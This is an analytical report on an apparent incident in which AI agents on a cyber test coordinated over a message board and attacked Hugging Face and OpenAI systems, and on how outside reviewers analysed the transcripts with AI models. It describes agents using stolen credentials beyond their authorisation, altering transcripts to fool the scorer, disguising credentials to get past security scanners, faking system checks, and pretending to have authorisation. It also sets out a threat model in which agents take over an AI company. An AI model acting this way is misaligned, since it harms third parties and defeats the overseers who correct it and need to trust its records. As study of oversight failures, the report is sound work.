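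Names on the message board help identify agents, since each name usually belonged to one agent, but agents could post under any name. Wijk and colleagues report that early on 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. Agents began signing messages partly because of this confusion, although at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

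Even a correct match identifies only the agent that carried out the action. PHASEONE10841 asked on the board on 9 July whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The reviewers think another agent, MARB051, probably passed the job to 38148c, which found them a day later. Hundreds of agents then benefited. A security team can cancel the credentials without knowing this history, but a reviewer needs to trace every step to explain how one request turned into an attack.

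The design of OpenAI's sandboxes had made attribution harder. Many of them shared one credential for the package repository, so investigators could not use the credential in the repository's log to tell which agent had made a request. OpenAI removed that credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but PHASEONE10841 soon noted that it could browse the replacement repository without a credential. If each agent run had its own credential, which the repository checked and logged, investigators could trace its requests without first searching a thousand transcripts. This would not help with credentials stolen elsewhere, which look the same whichever agent uses them.

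## Using AI models to read the records

Three people could not have read the transcripts in six days. Wijk and colleagues report that many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes). A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only a million tokens, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

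The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to analysis agents, AI agents that searched and summarised the records, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these agents managed sub-agents, which sometimes managed others. Wijk and colleagues think a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that he had half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation", from "slop", slang for poor AI-generated text.

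### From a sweep to a finding

On the first visit, an analysis agent checked random samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for a few kinds of behaviour. On later visits, the reviewers used classifier sweeps, in which a model checks every transcript for one specific behaviour. They eventually ran twelve sweeps over the full set, looking for behaviour such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages, deceiving humans, tampering with transcripts and trying to warn someone about what was happening.

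Each sweep led to a finding in roughly five steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts one context window at a time (a context window is the text a model can take in at once) and listed any entries that showed the behaviour.
2. It explained each entry, gave it a subcategory if one applied, and rated its importance from 1 to 5, with a reason for the rating.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and looked up the context in some of the transcripts.
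4. The analysis agent wrote a document on how common and how serious the behaviour was, with the most notable examples.
5. The reviewers read the document and some of the passages behind it.

The human reviewers therefore mostly saw material that AI models had selected in two rounds. But they also read many board messages themselves, along with some passages chosen at random or suggested by OpenAI's researchers. Greenblatt says they checked the most important claims by hand as well as they could, and tried to get the analysis agents to present their evidence clearly enough to check.

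OpenAI's cyber filters initially interfered with the analysis, so the company gave the reviewers access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. It also limited how many tokens they could process per minute, but raised this limit twice at their request. The last column of the table shows the estimated minimum time for one sweep of 1,300 transcripts. The estimate assumes an average of five million tokens per transcript, because OpenAI redacted some of the figures on the amount of data.

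| Visit | Tokens per minute | Checks for particular behaviours | Time for one full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | 40 million | Samples of 10 to 30 transcripts | 2 hours 43 minutes |
| 5 and 6 August | 180 million | Eight sweeps of about 285 transcripts | 36 minutes |
| 15 and 16 August | 400 million | Twelve sweeps of about 1,300 transcripts | 16 minutes |

On that assumption, twelve sweeps would have taken at least 32 hours at the original limit, but just over three hours at the final limit. The reviewers could therefore add four sweeps on their last visit, including one that led them to the 96 altered transcripts.

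The higher limits did not help the reviewers read faster. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard for the reviewers to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. The reviewers didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps (joint projects, team structures and evading security checks). Greenblatt writes that the reviewers reached a decent understanding of many of the key findings only on the last day of the third visit.

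### What the models got wrong

The analysis agents made some basic errors. One left out a large amount of data when drafting an early figure, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the reviewers asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, it found real examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors their analysis agents made.

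A false positive is a hit that turns out not to show the behaviour. The sweep for agents that tried or considered alerting humans produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The range suggests that some cases remained unclear even after the reviewers had looked at them.

False positives are a particular problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose five transcripts out of 1,300 show it and the sweep wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will produce about 13 false hits and at most five real ones, so most of its hits will be wrong even though it classified 99% of the other transcripts correctly. With so few hits, a person can check every one.

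The sweep's errors distort the count less when a behaviour is common. If 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, a sweep that missed 5% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would report 690, because the errors would largely cancel out. The published figure of roughly 700 could therefore be about right even if the sweep misjudged dozens of agents.

A false negative is a real case that the sweep misses, such as PHASEONE10841's altered transcript. Wijk and colleagues think the tampering sweep missed such cases mostly because agents often altered outputs through complicated background programs that were hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow.

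Some differences between sweeps come from definitions rather than mistakes. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. The reviewers published the lower figure and explained the difference. Another classifier could not reliably separate tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer directly, so the reviewers merged the two categories in their charts.

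An AI model sweeping the records can also find a real case but describe it badly. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. In their summary on Redwood's website, Wijk and colleagues present this as a representative example of the most severe attempts to deceive humans that they found. But the analysis agent that wrote it up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

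The reviewers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is worse than an occasional error because it biases the findings in one direction. The reviewers worry that it made agents seem less deceptive than they were, and perhaps more impressive and better coordinated. Running the same model again did not help with the malicious proposal, because the second agent interpreted it even more charitably than the first.

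### Why checking the hits is not enough

A reviewer who reads every hit can remove the false positives but won't learn about the cases the sweep missed. The random selections in step three don't solve this, because the analysis agent drew them from entries the sweep had already flagged.

To estimate the true number of cases, an investigator needs to know two things about the sweep. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of innocent transcripts that it leaves alone. If the sweep flags a share *q* of all transcripts, the estimated true share *p* is

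*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The reviewers describe the evidence in their 96 transcripts as clear. If that means there were no false positives, *c* is 1 and the formula reduces to *q*/*s*. The true number would then be 120 if the sweep caught 80% of the real cases, or 192 if it caught half. The reviewers did not publish an estimate of the sweep's sensitivity, so readers cannot choose between these numbers.

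If the sweep catches nothing, the formula gives no answer, because *q* and *s* are both zero and the result is zero divided by zero. A sweep with no hits is therefore reassuring only if someone has separately shown that it would find such cases. This applies to the reviewers' search for agents planning to manipulate their own chain of thought to fool the scorer, which found no evidence of such planning.

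*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows that a clean result can be very misleading. The study covered a company's AI agent for taking food and drink orders, whose conversations were checked by another model. In one batch of 100 conversations, the checking model failed none, but human reviewers who read them all confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, the model caught two of the nine recurring problems that people had found.

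In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote 114 notes describing defects in the cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. Its scoring scheme had no category for these defects, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The company's pass-or-fail check also did not use the scores. Problems that involved several turns were harder to catch than those visible in a single reply.

The reviewers' twelve sweeps used much more specific questions, so the same miss rate of four in five may not apply to them. But a model can overlook serious behaviour that nobody has asked it about, and the reviewers' early search for deception, which missed the altered outputs, had this weakness too.

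### The conflict of interest

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and 122 of the transcripts came from it. So the reviewers were using one of the models under investigation to read the evidence, including evidence about copies of itself.

Wijk and colleagues say they "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied" or deliberately misled them in some of its analysis. They note that the model had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. They also worry that reading transcripts full of agents colluding could have made collusion more salient to the analysis agents. They did not notice any specific lies, but aren't confident they would have.

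The errors the reviewers found in GPT-5.6 Sol's work are more likely to come from ordinary unreliability than from deliberate deception. The model's sweeps produced much of the most damaging evidence, including the altered transcripts, which a model trying to protect the other agents would have had every reason to leave out. This doesn't rule out deception, because a deceptive model might report what the reviewers were bound to discover and hide something worse. Greenblatt writes that the reviewers had no strong reason to believe the model would sabotage their work, though he doubts that future investigators will be able to count on this.

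A model could also favour itself without planning to deceive. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. One experiment asked models to rate the harmfulness of stories they had written, which is fairly close to judging misconduct. The effect may be weaker for an analysis agent that reads the record of a separate run. Investigators could check by having another model rate the same 122 transcripts and comparing the scores.

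The reviewers don't explain why they used GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI supplied free credits for it. OpenAI allowed only thirty extracts in the public report, so it would also have been difficult for the company to let unredacted chains of thought be sent to a competitor's model.

### How reliably models read long transcripts

Published tests suggest that models are fairly good at finding explicit evidence in a short record and worse at following a long one. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' verdicts on 200 randomly chosen runs by coding agents with the majority view of three human labellers. The models agreed strongly with people on three measures, including whether an agent had left its environment intact. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI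 systems* (2026), a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites 2025 work by Parikh and Wijk for a similar finding, that models detect explicit signs of cheating well and subtle ones less well.

Length alone makes models less accurate at reading records. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models on the longest quarter of agent records in each dataset. Their accuracy in judging individual steps fell by about 4 to 13 percentage points, and their accuracy in finding the first mistake fell by about 11 to 22 points. Tracing how an attack began, as an investigator must, is much like finding the first mistake.

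Even the long records in such research are short compared with those from this incident. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers 2,518 runs that it describes as long. They average 10 to 33 steps, depending on the test, and the longest has 200. The Hugging Face transcripts include those of agents that worked for days and wrote partly in private shorthand, so accuracy figures from published tests probably overstate how accurately a model would read them.

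### Testing the sweeps

The reviewers tested their estimated times against known ones, but they report no similar test of the sweeps. They had little time for one, though there are at least three ways to do it.

People could label a random sample by hand. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends writing explicit rules for the model, testing its labels against human labels on held-out examples, and then having people check a balanced selection from each class. That selection includes records in which the model found nothing, which is where any false negatives would be.

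Checking the tampering sweep for missed cases takes a lot of reading. Reading 100 of the roughly 1,200 transcripts it did not flag would take 5,000 hours, at 50 hours each. Even if reviewers found no missed cases in those 100, about 3% of the unflagged transcripts, or 36, could still be missed cases. Reviewers could label short passages instead, which would work for common behaviour, but a random selection of passages would probably contain no examples of rare behaviour.

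Planted test cases suit rare behaviour better. Reviewers would insert known examples, some obvious and some subtle, into copies of the transcripts and count how many the sweep found. If it found 45 out of 50, its sensitivity to examples of that kind would be about 90%, with a 95% interval of 78 to 97%. The altered outputs the reviewers had already confirmed would be suitable examples. However, people can plant only what they have thought of. A deceptive model running the sweep might also recognise the planted cases and report those while hiding real ones.

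A model from a second developer would help with both the conflict of interest and the shared habits of a single model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared judges from four model families with human verdicts on 100 agent runs. All four agreed substantially with people but made different kinds of mistakes. Claude Sonnet wrongly passed two of the 56 runs that people had failed and rejected 12 of the 44 that people had passed. Another judge wrongly passed about 18% of the runs that people had failed, and was more likely to be too lenient than too strict. Investigators could run two such models and spend their limited reading time on the cases where the models disagree.

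Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because the models can share a misunderstanding. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a model that counted false statements as an agent's hallucinations even when the agent had only attributed them to a teammate. Three new judges largely agreed when they labelled almost 11,000 items, but the researchers caution that this shows "reliability, not validity", and people had not yet finished labelling the comparison set. The same confusion could easily arise on a message board where hundreds of agents repeated one another's claims, so a person still has to read some of the passages on which the models agree.

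OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its models' reasoning to a rival. But reviewers could run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on machines at OpenAI's offices, so the transcripts would never leave the building. Even a weaker model could be useful, since it would only have to flag passages that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed over or described too favorably, for a person to read.

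## Judging what the agents knew, intended and concealed

A reviewer has to ask separately whether the agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, why they did it, whether they hid it, and from whom. An agent can knowingly break a rule without hiding it, or deceive a program without trying to deceive a person. Most of the evidence is the agents' written reasoning, so words such as "knew" and "wanted" mean here that an agent wrote down a fact or an aim and acted on it. This usage leaves open whether a model has beliefs or desires like a person's.

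### What the agents knew

OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues report that agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. Some also recognised that they were allowed to attack only certain systems. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

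In their checks of 10 to 30 transcripts, the reviewers found strong evidence that agents often recognised their own or other agents' actions as unintended. They found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, but the sample was too small to rule out that some agents had. If 20 random transcripts contained no such agent, up to about 14% of all the agents could still have reached that conclusion.

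The agents that held back are better evidence, because they acted on what they had written. One saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and did not take part. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against doing either on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials.

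A third agent found email credentials in the sandbox on Modal's machines and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It identified this as possible social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and asked on the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent, named 38148C, vetoed the email, and the third agent dropped the idea. An agent with the same name found the Hugging Face credentials and later got the first internal data out of a production server. If they are the same agent, it could evidently apply an ethical rule but did so very selectively, since it objected to a polite email and not to a break-in.

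OpenAI says there were other refusals. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the company as saying that some agents "walked away" from the group, but OpenAI doesn't say there how many. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

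### Why they joined the attack

The reviewers had analysis agents examine the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 am on 11 July, and tag every reason each one gave. The reviewers did not have time to check the tags closely.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
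| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two tags overlap heavily. At least 86 agents must have had both, so they are weak evidence of which reason mattered more. When an analysis agent picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The reviewers warn that these motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want someone else's transcript either to copy the answer or to learn how the scorer had judged it.

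The order of events fits the reviewers' explanation better than the one in OpenAI's technical report, which still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". By the time the main attack began, agents on the board had known for more than a day how to produce the correct flag for any task, and many were confident that their own task had no legitimate solution, so a list of answers would have been of little use to them. But OpenAI's explanation may well be right for a sizeable minority of agents, because an agent that still hoped to solve its task properly had good reason to look for a worked solution.

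Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. JAN183411, the first to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new and that it had enough budget left to help the "broader ecosystem". The main coordinator of the cheating projects hoped that Hugging Face's machines supplied the software the agents were supposed to attack, so that they could substitute an easier version. The reviewers could not establish why some agents believed in this connection. When the agents assigned to look for it did not find it, the coordinator seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

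These agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might help them pass the test. They had no apparent grievance against the company and no use for its data beyond the test.

### Cooperation and sacrifice

Only 21 of the 100 agents cited helping others as a reason for joining, but the agents cooperated much more often in the rest of their work. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the reviewers did not notice any free-riding. A few agents made explicit trades, but most gave help without one.

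Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks. An agent normally could not observe the scorer, because its run ended when it submitted its answer, so several left programs behind to report to the board after their runs ended. A fault in such a program could make the agent fail, and the agent would never see the result. Other agents volunteered to shut down the software they were supposed to attack, to find out whether a modified version would replace it. If the experiment failed, they could not get the original software back. One agent authorised such a test on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

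Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism towards peers. The evidence is mixed, because many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen the correct flag by a forbidden route, which they called being "poisoned", and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One volunteer with a very large remaining budget worried at first about giving up its chance. After other agents pressed it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

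The agent that first proposed leaving programs behind made the opposite choice and deleted its program minutes before submitting. It thought it had a good chance of passing and estimated that its planned experiment carried more risk than benefit. This suggests that agents valued the group's success but often weighed it against their own prospects. Human volunteers do much the same, so this doesn't rule out altruism, but the word seems a little too generous for the typical case.

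Over 90% of the 533 established board users joined the attack, up from about 20% before one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Nearly all these agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so they did not make hundreds of independent decisions. The participation rate is strong evidence that this model tended to join in under these conditions, but it doesn't show why.

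### What they concealed, and from whom

Agents put most of their effort into deceiving automated scorers. Whenever the reviewers saw an agent reason about tampering with its transcript, it wanted to fool a scorer of this kind rather than a person, though successful tampering would have misled human readers too.

Agents also frequently tried to get past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI. When a scanner rejected a file because it contained a stolen credential, one agent planned to disguise the credential. Others faked the results of OpenAI's checks on whether its systems were working properly. In the examples the reviewers saw, agents dealt with whatever was blocking their next step but did not seem to plan for a later investigation.

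The few clear attempts to mislead people were aimed at Hugging Face or other outside targets. Besides the malicious code change described as temporary diagnostics, there was a malicious file that an agent labelled as a metadata test. Another agent needed a stolen account to request access to a dataset, and preferred one that looked well established because the request was more likely to succeed. An investigator would treat these as ordinary deceptions if a human intruder had done the same, and they are ordinary deceptions here too.

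Some cases are harder to classify. One agent wanted to use a method that would look "less suspicious", but the analysis agent concluded from context that this agent was trying to get past an automated filter. Another considered keeping a technique off the message board in case other agents overused it and prompted someone to fix the weakness. According to ITPro, OpenAI also found that some agents had manipulated others by pretending to have authorisation.

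The reviewers found very little reasoning about deceiving OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's researchers told them that a separate search for severe deception had so far found nothing notable. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agents were in an automated test with no person to answer to, so they had little occasion to lie to one. The analysis agents also tended to read transcripts charitably, which makes the reviewers' finding weaker.

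No agent alerted a human. A handful considered it, but some decided that reporting wasn't their task and others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote after finding evidence of a serious breach. This was a failure to warn, not concealment, and the test gave the agents no obvious way to report. But agents with internet access did not look for one, and at least one had found email credentials and thought of using them to request data. Another agent called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs, but it posted the message to the board, where the other readers were mostly agents doing similar things.

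### Whether the test explains the conduct

Impossible tasks drew agents to the board. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved at least once.

Part of this difference is probably due to time. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task may go on for days and have many more chances to find the board. OpenAI also reports that agents it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. The published figures can't separate the effects of the pressure of an impossible task from those of the extra hours spent on it.

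An impossible task was not enough by itself to produce the behaviour. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have been given one of the 198 unsolved tasks, well over three times the number that used the board. Some of those that didn't use it ran on other models or had small budgets, but many agents evidently faced the same obstacle and still did not use the board.

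The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. Their instructions did say that other approaches would fail, but OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. If the agents had known this, they could have submitted the flag they had worked out and stopped. They would still have cheated, but they might not have attacked Hugging Face. The mistaken belief made their cheating far more elaborate and gave them a reason to hide it.

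These models had cheated elsewhere too. Fortune (2026) reports that METR could not confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities on software tasks because the model tried to cheat so often. OpenAI found similar behaviour in the training runs that contributed to the incident, including two cases that its training process rewarded. In one, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing it, by testing inputs and comparing outputs. Instead, it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. In the other, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the underlying system and changed the time there.

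The social media task resembles an ExploitGym task with no legitimate solution, because the agent could not finish it with the tools provided. In the library task, however, the agent had a legitimate way to make progress and chose a shortcut. This makes it hard to blame the incident on ExploitGym alone. ExploitGym gave the agents an opportunity to break rules, but they already tended to do so when it would earn a pass.

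### How far written reasoning reveals a motive

All these findings depend on taking the agents' reasoning more or less at face value. Research on reasoning models gives reason to trust some inferences from that reasoning more than others.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions that included hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a flaw let them earn a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

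A motive can therefore affect what a model does without appearing in its reasoning. This matters most for the negative findings, such as the near absence of plans to deceive OpenAI's staff, and less when an agent writes openly that it is cheating. Models can write reasoning that doesn't reflect their motives, but an agent has no obvious reason to invent a plan to fool the scorer and then carry it out.

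A hint in a multiple-choice question is also very different from a break-in that lasts for days. A model can use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues (2025) tested harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They argue that a model has much more trouble hiding what it is doing when it needs to reason in writing to do something difficult, and they found that models needed substantial help to avoid detection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to plan many steps and explain them to others. They probably could not have pursued a completely different large project without leaving signs of it in their reasoning.

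Training can make written reasoning less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but hid its intention. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which should reduce this problem. The agents also seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning, so they had little reason to falsify it for the scorer. In its own investigation, OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive graders.

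An investigator can test stated motives against behaviour. The agent that wrote about the risk of its experiment did delete its program, and the agent that received a veto did not send the email. Such matches are good evidence that the reasoning played some part in the decision. They are less useful when an agent gives several reasons. The agent that cited its impossible task and its peers' attacks as reasons for going ahead may have been influenced by both, one or neither. It could have already decided to continue and then written down a convenient justification. A transcript of one run can't show what the agent would have done if its peers had refused.

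### What reruns would add

Investigators could find out with reruns of the kind METR had proposed, changing one condition at a time. They would need a closed copy of the setting, with a simulated Hugging Face, to avoid harming anyone.

| Change from the original conditions | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Give agents long, difficult tasks that can be solved | Whether impossible tasks were necessary |
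| Tell agents that the scorer checks only the flag | Whether the mistaken belief led to the attack |
| Have the other agents on the board refuse to attack | How much agents followed their peers |
| State plainly how the attack would harm Hugging Face's users | Whether agents would knowingly cause more harm |
| Provide a working way to alert a person | Whether agents stayed silent because they had no channel |

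If participation fell from 90% to 20% when the other agents refused, that would support peer influence as an explanation much better than any quotation could. Testing for rare behaviour would take more runs, since even 300 runs without a single case would leave open a rate of up to about 1%. A model might also recognise the simulation and behave better than it would in a live system, so reviewers would need to treat a reassuring result with some caution.

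The reviewers could not do any of this with the internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but the agreement with OpenAI did not cover testing whether it would do something worse. It had also played only a small part in the attack, so its results would have given only a rough idea of how the internal model, which led the attack, would behave.

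After the incident, OpenAI ran one test of changed conditions, measuring how often a model compromised outside infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The company does not name the model or publish the original rate. It stopped running the internal research model on 25 July, so the results may well come from a different one. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, nobody can tell from the result which of them helped.

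Still, such a large drop is good evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on how a developer sets up the model. But it might not prevent an attack. If 5% of 20,000 agents would compromise outside systems under the original conditions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and in July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that hundreds of others then exploited.

### Rival readings

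The July essay *The Hugging Face Incident* called the attack a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. On this view, training gives a model the related goals of succeeding at its current task, repeating the kinds of action that worked before, and gaining abilities that will help it succeed in general. Much of what the reviewers later reported fits this view. However, it can explain the volunteers that gave up their own tasks only if their goal had broadened from passing their own tests to helping similar agents pass theirs.

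OpenAI's technical report emphasises persistence and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The company describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents happened to combine. Its training records, which the reviewers never saw, showed that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run that helped produce the internal research model, agents tried to probe systems outside the task more often. In one such run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the communication grew more serious as agents increasingly shared data they were not supposed to share.

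This evidence strongly supports OpenAI's account of how the behaviour developed, but it gives weaker support for calling the behaviour an outlier. If training was making the models more inclined to cheat and probe, the July attack was partly the result of that trend. OpenAI also values persistence because customers want models that can finish long tasks, and it acknowledges that it can't make every training task solvable. The exact combination may have been rare, but each part is likely to recur.

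Ajeya Cotra, one of the three reviewers, takes a much darker view, which she presents as her own and not METR's. She found more than a thousand agents working together on projects that outlasted individual runs, with some sacrificing their own chances and many trying to falsify their records. She had expected to find only a few that had escaped separately and tried to steal answers. The typical publicly known case from six months earlier involved a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover, in which agents would first gain control of the AI company.

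She claims that within six months agents will probably be capable of maintaining a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, though she does not predict a takeover in that time. Agents with that presence could bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more of its work to AI.

"More than halfway" is Cotra's impression, since nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover. Her argument also depends on a step from fooling a program to fooling people, and the agents, which worked hard to fool a program, hardly tried to fool OpenAI's staff. Cotra accepts this, but thinks they could easily have turned the same effort on human investigators if that had served their goal. The altered transcripts and the administrator access that agents gained inside OpenAI on 19 July support her claim about ability, but they don't show that the agents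 wanted to remain hidden or to control anything once their tests were over.

OpenAI is better placed to explain where the behaviour came from, and nothing in the transcripts suggests that the agents had a goal beyond passing the test. But Cotra is right that this limited goal is not very reassuring. To pass the test, the agents took over another company's servers. They knew that they had no permission, and they carried on in almost every case.

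## How outside review differs from a laboratory's own testing and investigation

A laboratory normally tests a model before release and investigates if something goes wrong. Outside reviewers can add to both the testing and the investigation, but they cannot replace either. OpenAI could trace the agents' habits back to their training because it had records that the outside reviewers never saw, though the reviewers had less reason to protect the company.

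### Testing, investigation and outside review

The table compares the three activities. The last column describes a voluntary review like the one by METR and Redwood.

| | Testing before release | The laboratory's investigation | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure what a model can do and decide which safeguards it needs | Stop the harm, find the cause and make repairs | Give outsiders an account they have reason to trust |
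| Data | Results from chosen conditions | Any record the laboratory holds | Records the laboratory agrees to supply |
| Powers | Change the test and run it again | Stop runs, shut down models, question staff | Ask for records and disclose what is missing |
| Incentives | Get accurate results, but also release the model | Prevent a repeat, but also limit blame and legal claims | Keep a reputation for honesty, but also keep access |
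| Publication | The laboratory decides | The laboratory decides | Both sides agree terms |

A test measures what its designers chose to measure, and its score can leave out a great deal. According to the table of events in OpenAI's technical report, agents took over some of ExploitGym's own systems at about 17:00 on 19 July. At 17:34 they solved what OpenAI calls "the intended evaluation challenge", and three minutes later staff began stopping the runs. A score would count the challenge as solved and omit the takeover.

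Researchers can repeat a test with one condition changed, but investigators can't repeat an incident, so they depend on whatever records survive. OpenAI's later test of how often models attack outside systems during ExploitGym measures what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. The company also plans to run such tests on models it uses only internally, like the one that led this attack.

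OpenAI also supervised the ExploitGym tests less than much of its routine work. Before the incident, it already used AI monitors to read its agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. It did not use them on these tests, even though it had asked the agents to break into software with the usual filters off.

### What only insiders could do

Outside reviewers have no power to stop agents that are still inside a company's systems. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July at 12:03, about five and a half hours before staff began stopping runs. In that time, agents read hundreds of OpenAI's passwords and keys, took control of a machine that ran the package repository, and created a new administrator account. The METR and Redwood reviewers arrived ten days later.

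Even OpenAI's own staff found containment difficult. By 23 July, they had reported shutting down all work that used the internal research model's family. They then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. An outside reviewer would have had little chance of finding that version without a full list of OpenAI's running models.

Insiders can also search far more widely. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs, while the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI also worked with JFrog, which makes the package repository software, to reproduce the weaknesses the agents had found and check the repairs. That work protects other companies that use the same software, and a laboratory can begin it long before the details are safe to publish.

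OpenAI could also change its training plans, whereas an outside reviewer could only recommend that it do so. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

The main weakness of an internal investigation is that the company under investigation decides what to look for and how to describe it. OpenAI revised its public account as it learned more, which is reasonable, but its updates could mislead readers. Dubach records one update in which OpenAI said that Astra, its next model, was not involved. The technical report later disclosed that a model from the same family had played a part on 19 July. Both statements can be true, but few readers of the update would have guessed that a related model was involved.

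OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, reviewed the company's investigation, as did the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes the committee's oversight as independent, but the committee is part of the organisation, and the technical report includes none of the committee's conclusions.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff saw important signs of trouble three times before the attack. The following account comes from OpenAI's own report.

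| When | What staff saw | What they did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI does not say | Training continued with both available |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Agents had gained administrator access to the repository the day before |
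| 4 and 5 July | The repository failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control | Replaced it, removed a shared credential and told JFrog about the weakness | Leaders of the response did not realise how important the agents' messages were |

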